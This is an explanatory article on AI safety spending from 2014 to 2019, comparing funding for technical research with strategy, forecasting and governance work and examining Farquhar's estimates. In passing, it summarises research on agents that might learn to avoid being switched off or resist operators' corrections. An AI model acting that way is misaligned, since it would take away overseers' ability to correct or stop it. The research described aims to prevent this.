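# Strategy, forecasting and governance versus technical research in early AI safety spending, 2014–2019

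## What technical, strategy, forecasting and governance work meant in early AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism reported in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that two institutes, one in California and one in Oxford, did nearly all of this work in 2014. Part of the field's funding paid for people who did no technical research. They studied the politics of an AI race, surveyed experts about when advanced AI would arrive, or tried to work out which developments matter most for humanity's distant future. Some who look back on those years, though, including the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose, describe a field that put theory first.

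Whether the early field looks heavy on theory can depend a good deal on whether these people count as part of it. Including them can raise or lower theory's share of spending, depending on which spending goes into the numerator and which into the denominator.

### The main organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It pursued a mathematical research agenda in this period. Farquhar noted in his AI Impacts post that the agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data.

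The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilization. AI was one of several subjects it studied. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

AI Impacts is a forecasting project that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. The typical questions listed on its website include what to believe about the timeline of AI development and how fast that development is likely to be.

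The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit also founded in 2014, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its main role in this history was running a program of AI safety research grants with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety in 2015. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

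Some research groups did both technical and strategy work. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving members, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts, which did no technical research, was based at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *AI Impacts*, lists Grace as primary investigator and MIRI as her institution for a $49,310 grant to the project. Classifying all of MIRI's work as technical and all of FHI's as strategy would therefore be wrong in both cases. The error for AI Impacts is probably small in dollars, but the error for FHI may not be.

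### Technical research

Technical research studies how to design, train or understand AI systems so that they behave safely. The examples in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, include Stuart Russell's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and Dan Weld's work on machine learning whose decisions people can follow.

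Theoretical research is technical research that proceeds mainly by mathematics or conceptual argument. One example is a 2016 paper, *A formal solution to the grain of truth problem*, by Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. The problem arises when two players each try to predict the other by weighing up a list of strategies the other might follow. Prediction can go badly wrong if the opponent's real strategy is missing from the list. But the opponent also chooses that strategy by reasoning from a list, so the list must include the best play of someone who reasons over that same list. The paper constructs such a set of strategies. In its annual review for 2016, FHI described the result as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. The proof is about idealized reasoners and did not require training a system.

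Experimental research involves training or testing machine-learning systems. Sandberg's list of FHI papers includes *Trial without error* (2017), by William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something disastrous, so the researchers had a person watch the agent during training and block such actions before they took effect. They tested the method on Atari games.

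Method, rather than subject, determines whether a paper counts as theory or experiment. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind and Armstrong, concerns reinforcement learning, a practical machine-learning technique. An agent that people repeatedly switch off may learn from the interruptions and change its behavior. Orseau and Armstrong worked out mathematically how certain agents could avoid this, so the paper counts as theory. A count by subject would probably put it with the experiments.

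### Strategy work

Strategy is the umbrella term for non-technical research on AI risk. In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led FHI's governance program, distinguished safety research, which concerns how AI is built, from governance research, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. His distinction also works well for separating safety research from strategy work as a whole. Three kinds of strategy work appear in the spending record.

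**Macrostrategy** was FHI's name for research on which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-run future. Much of it was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a manuscript in 2018, is a representative example. It introduces the idea that at some level of technological development, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless the world has first left its present "semi-anarchic" condition.

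Little in that argument is specific to AI, which makes it hard to count spending on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists superintelligence as one interest alongside population ethics, human enhancement and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has found no sign of alien civilizations. It is therefore unclear how much of a macrostrategist's salary counts as AI safety spending. Farquhar dealt with mixed organizations by looking at their projects and estimating the proportion that concerned AI safety. That is sensible, though another person could estimate a different proportion from the same projects.

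**Forecasting** work tried to estimate when and how advanced AI will arrive. The best-known example from these years is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts with Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Evans. Part of a draft, reproduced in Dafoe's slides *Governing the AI Revolution*, shows how much the wording of a question could affect the answers. Respondents asked when every occupation could be automated gave substantially later dates than a separate group asked when machines would outperform people at every task, though the two questions are logically close to the same. The survey is decent evidence of what researchers believed in 2016 but weak evidence of when these milestones will be reached. Dafoe cautioned in his agenda that the respondents were not forecasting experts and had no known record of giving calibrated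 probabilities.

**Governance research** studies the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. One example is Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which GovAI, the governance center inside FHI, summarized in its 2018 annual report. Ding compared China's AI strategy with the country's earlier plans for science and technology. He also devised an index of a country's AI potential, based on drivers such as hardware, data and skilled scientists, and used it to benchmark China's capabilities.

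Organizations used these labels more loosely at the time than the definitions suggest. The Future of Humanity Institute reported the expert survey under AI strategy in its 2016 review, but later put it under "AI Safety" on its closing page, in the same list as *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In 2018 GovAI listed the survey among the products of a governance center. Dafoe's agenda places both forecasting and AI safety within the "technical landscape" of governance research. A count that relies on organizations' own headings will therefore put the same paper, and the salaries behind it, in different categories depending on which heading it uses. Under the definitions here, the survey is forecasting, and hence strategy work, because its subject is the arrival of AI and it offers no method for making a system safe.

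Governance research can also be mathematical. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a formal model of rival AI projects that must choose between speed and caution. It looks much like theoretical research, but it is governance research because it models how the competitors behave.

Some spending, such as that on the outreach and rationality training Farquhar mentions, belongs in a total for the field but is neither technical research nor strategy work.

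### Three ways to count theory

A hypothetical field spends $10m in a year: $3m on theoretical research, $3m on experimental research and $4m on strategy work. Three people try to say how theoretical the field is.

One of them leaves out strategy and divides spending on theoretical research by spending on all technical research. This **technical-only count** gives $3m out of $6m, or 50%. Another divides the same $3m by the field's total spending of $10m, and this **whole-field count** gives 30%. The third reasons that strategists, like theorists, do not train machine-learning systems, and so adds strategy to theory before dividing by total spending. This **non-experimental count** gives $7m out of $10m, or 70%.

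Less than a third of the field's money went to theory, and more than two thirds of the same budget went to people who ran no experiments on AI systems. The last column of the table shows the result if strategy spending is only $1m and the rest stays the same.

| Count | Numerator | Denominator | With $4m of strategy work | With $1m of strategy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical-only | Theory | Theory + experiments | 50% | 50% |
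| Whole-field | Theory | All spending | 30% | 43% |
| Non-experimental | Theory + strategy | All spending | 70% | 57% |

The whole-field count and the non-experimental count always differ by the strategy share, meaning strategy spending divided by all AI safety spending in the same year. This is because the two counts have the same denominator and their numerators differ by exactly the strategy spending. The difference is 40 percentage points in the larger version of the field and 14 in the smaller one. The choice of count therefore matters much more in a year when strategists received a large part of the money than in a year when they received a few percent.

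The right count depends on the question. The technical-only count is the fair test of the complaint that theorists took money or attention that experimenters should have had. That complaint compares two kinds of technical research, so the number of strategists doesn't affect it. The whole-field count is the natural one for asking what donors as a group paid for.

The non-experimental count is suited to assessing the criticism that the field had too little contact with working AI systems. It is also the easiest count to misuse, because "non-experimental" can be mistaken for "speculative". The expert survey collected data from hundreds of researchers, and Ding's index drew on data about national capabilities. Neither involved an experiment on a machine-learning system, but it would be odd to call either one theory.

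### When a grant counts

Every share also depends on when grants are counted. Award-date accounting records the full grant in the year the funder announces it, while spending-date accounting spreads it over the years in which the recipient spends it.

Suppose a funder awards $5m to a new strategy center, to be spent at $1m a year for five years, while technical groups make up the rest of the field and receive a steady $4m a year in total. If grants are counted in the year they are awarded, strategy's share of funding is 56% in the first year ($5m of $9m) and zero in the next four. If they are counted in the years the money is spent, the share is 20% every year. Both methods give the same share over the full five years ($5m of $25m), but the annual figures by award date show a sharp rise and fall in strategy funding, while those by spending date show no change.

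Spending dates better reflect what people were doing, and Farquhar used them where he could. But outsiders seldom see when a grantee spends its money, so for the grants FLI awarded in 2015 he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, partly because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. He took the schedule from aggregate data and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants.

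Award dates are easier to find, but an award may never turn into work. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3m. According to Sandberg, a large part of it remained unspent because the philosophy faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. Counting by award date puts the whole sum in 2018, including the unspent part. Similarly, the £1.4m that FHI reported raising in 2016 refers to new pledges and doesn't show the institute's budget for that year.

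Regranting can also lead to double counting. Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, an FHI project, through FLI. A tally that includes both FLI's grants and FHI's budget would count that money twice. Farquhar listed the center only under FHI, but acknowledged that there was so much regranting that he might have missed other cases.

The worst errors come from mixing announced grants and actual spending in a single fraction. In the invented example, the field spends $5m in the first year. Dividing the newly announced $5m strategy grant by that spending gives a strategy share of 100%, even though $4m of the spending was on technical work.

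## 2014 and 2015: from an even split to mostly technical spending

The main source for AI safety spending in 2014 and 2015 is Farquhar's estimate, first published in February 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He estimated that strategy work made up 46% of the field's spending in 2014 and 28% in 2015. Strategy's share fell because spending on technical research more than doubled, while spending on strategy rose by about a sixth.

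### How Farquhar made the estimate

Farquhar counted the budgets of organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk that AI systems far more capable than people cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He included self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed him to. He left out computer scientists who worked on topics such as verification and transparency for other reasons, and people who worked on near-term AI policy. The computer scientists probably far outnumbered the policy people, so a broader definition of the field would probably reduce strategy's share.

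He took MIRI's budget from figures it had published for a fundraiser and based FHI's on a conversation. For companies, he asked some industry researchers and some people outside industry how much time individual researchers spent on AI safety, then assumed $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He counted mixed organizations only in part, and counted the grants FLI awarded in 2015 mostly in later years. A few of his entries for 2016 and 2017 were outright guesses.

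The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the research project behind the estimate. That connected Farquhar to one of the funders he was counting, but FLI's grants barely affect his totals for 2014 and 2015. A bigger problem is that he gave his figures to the nearest $10,000, although some of them rest on a remembered conversation, so a share of 46% means only "a bit under half".

### Where the extra money went

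The table gives Farquhar's estimates in millions of dollars. It lists the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), which FHI set up in 2015 with a grant from FLI, separately from the rest of FHI.

| | Category | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Technical | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Industry researchers | Technical | 0 | 0.70 |
| FHI, apart from SAIRC | Strategy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SAIRC | Strategy | 0 | 0.13 |
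| **Total** | | **1.75** | **3.28** |
| **Strategy share** | | **46%** | **28%** |

The field spent $1.53m more in 2015 than in 2014. MIRI accounted for $0.70m of the increase, industry researchers for another $0.70m and SAIRC for the remaining $0.13m. FHI's own spending did not change. Without MIRI's growth alone, or without the industry spending alone, strategy's share would have been 36%, so each explains about half of the fall in that share.

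MIRI's growth fits what it reported at the time. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. It was planning workshops for the summer and had begun to pay productive members of its local study groups for part-time research. MIRI also reported raising $1.24m in contributions during 2014, which is income rather than spending but suggests that the $0.95m figure is roughly the right size.

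The industry figure is much less reliable. At $300,000 each, $0.70m pays for only 2.3 full-time researchers, so miscounting one person would change the total noticeably. Farquhar also attributed $0.15m of it to OpenAI, which launched in December 2015 and can hardly have spent that much on safety research before the end of the year. Removing OpenAI would raise strategy's share for 2015 from 28% to 30%.

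Researchers in industry also cost more than researchers at a university. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, asked the institute's academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about its finances. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records that a year of a researcher's time cost FHI between £55,000 and £77,000, depending on how much travel and administration one includes. That is about $92,000 to $128,000 at Beckstead's conversion of £600,000 to roughly $1m. If the 2.3 industry researchers had cost $128,000 each, the field would have spent about $2.9m in 2015 and strategy's share would have been 32%. So part of the apparent shift toward technical research was a shift toward more expensive researchers. Farquhar himself warned that a lightly funded researcher who left a nonprofit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much in his figures without having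 ten times the impact.

Farquhar's figures for 2014 and 2015 leave out some groups. He recorded no spending on rationality training in either year, though he noted that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, spent $920,000 in 2015. Counting all of that as AI safety spending would cut strategy's share for 2015 to 22%. That would overstate CFAR's spending on AI safety, since much of its teaching was for a wider audience, but Farquhar did include CFAR in his totals for later years.

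The figures also omit small strategy groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which was still looking for money to start its research in April 2014. CSER had received £60,000 in seed funding and another £24,000 so that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was moving there from FHI, could spend more time on the centre. Even if CSER had spent all £84,000 on AI strategy in 2014, strategy's share would have risen only from 46% to about 50%.

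None of these changes reverses the fall between 2014 and 2015. How FHI's budget is divided affects the estimate more, because FHI accounted for all of the estimated strategy spending in 2014.

### What FHI's $0.80m paid for

FHI did a good deal of work unrelated to AI. Its total budget was about £700,000 a year when Beckstead asked, or roughly $1.2m at his exchange rate, and paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. Farquhar's $0.80m would be a little over two thirds of that budget.

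Two thirds looks somewhat high. FHI was running a project on systemic risk with the insurer Amlin, and had just won a grant for population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Its staff also advised governments on risks from new technology in general. More than 80% of its money came from two large projects with industry and academic funders, and only Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important.

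Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the effect of this a few months earlier, in the comments on Hallquist's *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* (2013). After another grant ended, FHI depended heavily on the insurance project to keep its key researchers. He thought the project was worth doing in its own right, partly because good work on a conventional subject would lend credibility to FHI's more speculative research. But he acknowledged that it took some staff time away from existential risk, and that FHI had to tailor some of its research to its funders.

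On the other hand, AI was the most prominent subject at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2014. FHI reported more than 20 publications and policy reports that year and named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the highlight. The book discusses how AI might come to exceed human abilities and how people could keep control of it. Beckstead listed six staff members who had made progress on AI risk over the previous few years, including Bostrom, Dewey, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. If AI safety took half of FHI's budget rather than two thirds, FHI would have spent about $0.58m on it, and strategy's share for 2014 would have been 38%.

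Some of FHI's AI work was also technical. Farquhar put the whole $0.80m under strategy, even though he described FHI's 2014 work as macrostrategy "with limited technical work". MIRI noted in its review that FHI had made some progress on technical research that year. One example is *Corrigibility*, a paper on designing an AI system that does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it. MIRI counted the paper among its own technical reports for 2014, but FHI's Armstrong was one of its authors, as the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records.

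There is no breakdown of the budget, but staff costs give a rough idea of how much went to work like this. FHI had hired Armstrong and Dewey as technical AI safety researchers, and two researchers at FHI's rates cost between $0.18m and $0.26m a year, or 23% to 32% of the $0.80m. The following table uses a quarter as an illustration, not an estimate of what FHI spent.

| | Strategy share, 2014 | Strategy share, 2015 |
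|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's categories | 46% | 28% |
| With a quarter of FHI's $0.80m moved to technical research | 34% | 22% |

Moving $0.20m into the technical category is enough to change 2014 from an even split to about two thirds technical, but the technical share still rises in 2015.

A quarter could be too much for 2014, since Armstrong also did governance research, such as *Racing to the Precipice*. It could also be too little for 2015, when Owain Evans joined FHI to work on how AI systems could learn human preferences.

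There is an equally good reason to move money from technical research to strategy. Farquhar put MIRI's whole budget under technical research, but MIRI reported publishing 15 strategic analyses, five papers or chapters on AI strategy and 54 expert interviews in 2014, alongside 14 technical papers and reports. It also supported AI Impacts with money donors had earmarked for it. If a fifth of MIRI's $0.95m went to strategy, that would almost exactly offset the quarter taken from FHI, and strategy's share for 2014 would be 45%.

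A fifth may well be too high. An interview takes much less work than a technical paper, and MIRI had started nearly all of the interviews in 2013 or early 2014, before it decided to do fewer of them. It was deliberately moving toward technical research throughout the year. Still, it would be a mistake to adjust FHI's budget for its technical work without also adjusting MIRI's for its strategy work. Strategy probably received between a third and a half of the money in 2014, but it is hard to be more exact.

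FHI's 2015 figure is even less reliable. Farquhar gave $0.80m as the figure for both 2014 and 2015, but FHI's finances were changing. The project that paid for Bostrom's salary and FHI's core activities was due to end in August 2015, and FHI had not yet found a replacement when Beckstead asked. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom won a €2m grant from the European Research Council in September 2015, and four new researchers joined that year, two of them on the insurance and population ethics projects. FHI could therefore have grown in 2015 without spending more on AI. An unchanged figure is plausible, but it looks more like a round number carried forward than a separate estimate.

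### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The largest new source of money in 2015 was Elon Musk's $10m pledge for a grant program, but hardly any of it appears in that year's spending. Musk made the pledge after attending a conference on AI that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January. That month, FLI also published an open letter, signed by leading AI researchers, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial".

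Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7m from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI kept about $4m for later grants. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making the other grants smaller.

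Most of the projects were technical. They included work on learning what people want by observing their behavior, making AI systems explain their decisions, and proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended. Open Philanthropy counted six projects on policy and strategy, or 16% of the total. Strategy's share of the money was larger, because the grant for SAIRC alone was $1.5m, about 21% of the round. Many of the other projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy remarked was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

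Not all of this money funded new safety research. Open Philanthropy became more worried that researchers would describe work they already planned to do as AI safety. It also thought that some of the policy projects, and eight grants to people and organizations in the effective altruism community, might have gone ahead without the program. Farquhar classified FLI's projects mainly from their abstracts, so his figures cannot separate new work from relabeled existing work. This affects technical spending more than strategy spending because there were more technical projects.

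SAIRC was a joint center of FHI and CSER. It aimed to develop policies that governments and companies could use to reduce the long-term risks of AI, and to do so before anyone built a system that exceeded human abilities in most areas. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Because Farquhar listed the whole center under FHI, his figures may credit Oxford with some money that Cambridge spent.

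The center also combined strategy with technical work. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the grant as funding both policy and technical research, and FHI was advertising for machine-learning researchers as well as policy analysts. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed three early results, which were a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should share their work openly, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a mathematical paper on switching off AI systems. Counting part of the center's budget as technical research would barely change the split for 2015, when the center spent only $0.13m, but it would matter more once the center was fully running.

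### Why the grants appear mainly from 2016

FLI announced the grants in mid-2015. It expected most projects to start by September and planned to fund them for up to three years. Because of how its own funding worked, it paid the money as a series of one-year grants. Some recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan ahead and to get their universities' approval for new staff.

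Farquhar assumed that SAIRC was the only FLI grantee to spend anything in 2015. His $0.13m for the center is about what it would have spent in the last three months of the year if it spread its $1.5m evenly over three years. Zero is probably too low for the other grantees, because Open Philanthropy wrote in April 2017 that the projects had been running for a year and a half, which implies that they started around October 2015.

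The possible error is fairly small. The rest of the round, about $5.5m, would have added about $0.46m to spending in the last quarter of 2015 if spread evenly over three years. Even if none of that went to strategy, strategy's share for the year would fall only from 28% to 25%.

Counting by award date would make a much larger difference. The $7m that FLI announced was more than twice what Farquhar thought the whole field spent in 2015, but most of it paid for work in 2016 and later.

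## 2016 and 2017: many new technical projects, few new strategy groups

In 2016, money from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round reached researchers, and the field's total spending doubled from $3.28m to $6.56m, according to Farquhar. Strategy work received $1.50m of the 2016 total, or 23%. In February 2017, he forecast total spending of $9.09m for that year, with $2.14m, or 24%, for strategy, but called the forecast "a very loose guess".

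| Spending ($m) | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy work | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0.04 | not given |
| **Total** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |
| **Strategy share** | **28%** | **23%** | **24%** |

Strategy's share fell in 2016 because technical spending grew by 98%, while strategy spending grew by 61%. Academic researchers spent $1.22m on technical AI safety that year, up from nothing in Farquhar's figures for 2015. The money was spread over 21 projects, 20 of which had FLI grants. Companies added another $0.90m, two thirds of it at DeepMind.

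The DeepMind figure is probably too high. Farquhar put its safety research at $1.00m, roughly the yearly cost of the three or four researchers he thought it had at the end of 2016. But he noted that most of them had joined right at the end of the year. If DeepMind spent $0.40m, the same as in 2015, strategy's share for 2016 would be 25%.

### Who received the strategy money

Ten projects make up the strategy total. FHI and SAIRC, its joint center with Cambridge, account for $1.20m of the $1.50m in 2016.

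| Strategy spending ($m) | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, apart from SAIRC | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| SAIRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harvard: mechanism design | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Michigan: AI threats to the financial system | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism: uncertainty in AI safety | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Stanford: transition to an AI economy | 0.03 | 0.02 |
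| Global Politics of AI group | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AI Impacts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cornell: computational complexity | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **1.50** | **2.14** |

The money in every entry except FHI's own budget and the Global Politics of AI group came from FLI's 2015 grants. Those grants paid for $0.78m of strategy work in 2016, slightly more than half of that year's total. Without them, strategy spending would have fallen below its 2015 level.

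The $1.20m for FHI and SAIRC is hard to reconcile with FHI's total spending. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation* (Larks, 2016), a pseudonymous donor's comparison of AI safety charities, put FHI's 2016 spending at £1.1m, or about $1.38m. If both figures are right, 87% of FHI's spending went to AI strategy.

Strategy was one part of a varied program at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2016. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists macrostrategy, AI strategy, technical AI safety and the safety of biotechnology as its four main research areas. FHI's technical researchers met with DeepMind's every week. The institute also hired Piers Millett, a specialist on biological weapons policy, and recruited the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up an institute for the academic study of effective altruism. Work on AI strategy expanded too, and Miles Brundage joined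 SAIRC as a policy researcher.

The $0.50m for SAIRC is also doubtful, since it is just a third of the center's $1.5m grant. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) names only Brundage as a new hire for the center in 2016. A researcher cost FHI at most about $128,000 a year in 2014, so either SAIRC also paid for existing staff and for work at Cambridge, or it spent less than $0.50m. Halving the $0.50m would reduce strategy's share for 2016 to 20%.

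Farquhar's figures for small groups are too low, apparently because he counted only what they received from FLI. He gave the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, about $40,000 for 2016, while Larks put its spending at about $170,000. Some of that paid for work on other subjects, such as feeding people after a disaster. Even if GCRI had spent all of it on AI strategy, strategy's share would have risen only to 24%.

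### Moving the borderline projects

Some of the academic projects look out of place in the strategy category. The Harvard grant was for mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people or programs pursuing their own goals produce a result the designer wants. It applied this to the architecture of AI systems, which sounds more like technical research than strategy. The Cornell grant was for computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. That could support a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but it could equally be technical work.

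Michigan's $200,000 grant went to Michael Wellman. His summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System* starts from the 2008 financial crisis and treats such crises as shocks to people's beliefs, for example about the value of assets. A study of how trading programs could cause such a shock would be useful, but it has little to do with the arrival of advanced AI. It would count as governance research if it were mainly about market rules and as technical research if mainly about the programs' behavior.

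These three grants total $0.15m in 2016. Counting them as technical research, or excluding them from the field altogether, reduces strategy's share from 23% to 21%. Open Philanthropy had already used a narrower category than Farquhar, counting six policy and strategy projects in FLI's 2015 round where he put eight under strategy.

Moving only these three would be one-sided, because some of the projects under AI ethics fit the definition of governance research. One of them, at Oxford, was to work toward a code of ethics for AI research, which is a norm for how people build AI. Another entry covers the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-led center that planned to study both policy and value alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. Farquhar listed the center at only $0.05m for 2016 but $0.50m for 2017.

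The next table shows how each change affects strategy's share. The change for FHI and SAIRC moves a quarter of their combined budget to technical research, the same illustrative fraction used for 2014 and 2015. In 2016 a quarter was $0.30m, enough to pay two or three researchers at FHI's earlier rates. Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans worked on technical safety at FHI that year, as did Jan Leike for part of it.

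| | Strategy share, 2016 | Strategy share, 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's categories | 23% | 24% |
| Harvard, Cornell and Michigan moved to technical research | 21% | 22% |
| The Leverhulme Centre and the Oxford ethics code moved to strategy | 24% | 29% |
| A quarter of FHI and SAIRC moved to technical research | 18% | 19% |
| All three changes | 18% | 23% |

Only the change to FHI matters much for 2016. The small academic grants are debatable, but they are too small to change the overall result. In 2017 the Leverhulme Centre also matters, but the 29% overstates its effect because some of the centre's planned work on value alignment was presumably technical.

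### Mistakes in the published figures

Farquhar's text and tables disagree in several places. He writes that AI strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows an increase from $0.93m to $1.50m, or 61%. The itemized spending supports the higher figure, since SAIRC added $0.37m and the eight smaller projects added $0.30m, while FHI's other strategy spending fell by $0.10m. The 20% may be left over from an earlier draft. It is close to the 16% growth in strategy spending in 2015, and the combined strategy spending of FHI and SAIRC grew by 29% in 2016.

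He also seems to have swapped the AI ethics and outreach rows in his summary table, which gives ethics $0.16m and outreach $1.10m for 2017. The individual projects add up to the reverse, since ethics includes two new $0.50m programs, one at the Leverhulme Centre and one at Carnegie Mellon University. The first table in this section corrects the swap. It doesn't affect strategy's share unless ethics is counted as strategy, but readers of the summary table could wrongly infer a sudden boom in publicity about AI risk.

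Farquhar gave two totals for 2017, $9.09m in the table and $10.5m beside a chart. The chart total includes his guess of $1m for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he left out of the table. The remaining difference of about $0.4m is unexplained. Strategy accounts for 24% of the smaller total and 20% of the larger one.

Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organizations had explicit AI safety programs in 2016, but his itemized list covers only about 33. It has 45 entries, many of them at the same institutions. One reader asked him for a list of the 50. He may have counted some groups without estimating their budgets, but his spending totals include only those on the itemized list.

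### How much the 2017 forecast depends on FHI

Farquhar expected FHI's budget apart from SAIRC to rise from $0.70m to $1.30m, which accounts for $0.60m of the $0.64m forecast increase in strategy spending. If that budget had stayed the same, strategy's share would have fallen to 18%.

The Future of Humanity Institute planned to make AI strategy a stronger focus in 2017 and was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations, so there were good reasons to expect it to grow. It launched a governance program that year, but too late to have added much to 2017 spending. Farquhar had not interviewed the centers to check how fast they could grow. He put three new ones, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, at exactly $0.50m each, figures that look like placeholders.

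A year later, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (Larks, 2017) reported what some organizations had spent. MIRI had spent about $1.9m, close to the forecast of roughly $2m. GCRI had spent about $117,000 on all its work, against a forecast of $30,000 for AI alone. FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the comparison, so the review can't be used to check the forecast for FHI, which matters most.

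Larks also described CSER, at Cambridge, which Farquhar's list includes only through SAIRC. CSER had an annual budget of around £750,000, and Larks estimated that a bit less than half went to AI risk, or roughly $0.45m at the exchange rate Larks had used for FHI. Adding all of that to strategy would raise the forecast share from 24% to 27%. The 27% is probably too high, because CSER shared SAIRC with FHI and some CSER researchers were working on the mathematics of decision theory.

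A share of about a quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2017, though plausible changes to the entries for FHI and Cambridge alone could put it anywhere from 18% to 27%.

### AI Impacts, on about $60,000 a year

AI Impacts is the best-documented of the small strategy groups. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced two grants in July 2015. FHI gave $8,700 to support the project until September, and FLI gave $49,310 for the following year. The grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Grace added that the project no longer urgently needed support.

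Open Philanthropy became the main known funder after that. It gave $32,000 in December 2016 for work on strategic questions about advanced AI. In June 2018 it renewed its support with a grant of $100,000 over two years, which it paid through MIRI.

In late 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) recommended $70,000 for AI Impacts from the fund itself and $30,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund warned that some of the recommended grants might not go ahead. AI Impacts also lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, the company Fathom Computing and private donors among its supporters.

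| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FHI | $8,700 |
| 2015 | FLI | $49,310 |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 over two years |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (recommended) | $70,000 |
| Late 2019 | Jaan Tallinn (recommended) | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | **$290,010** |

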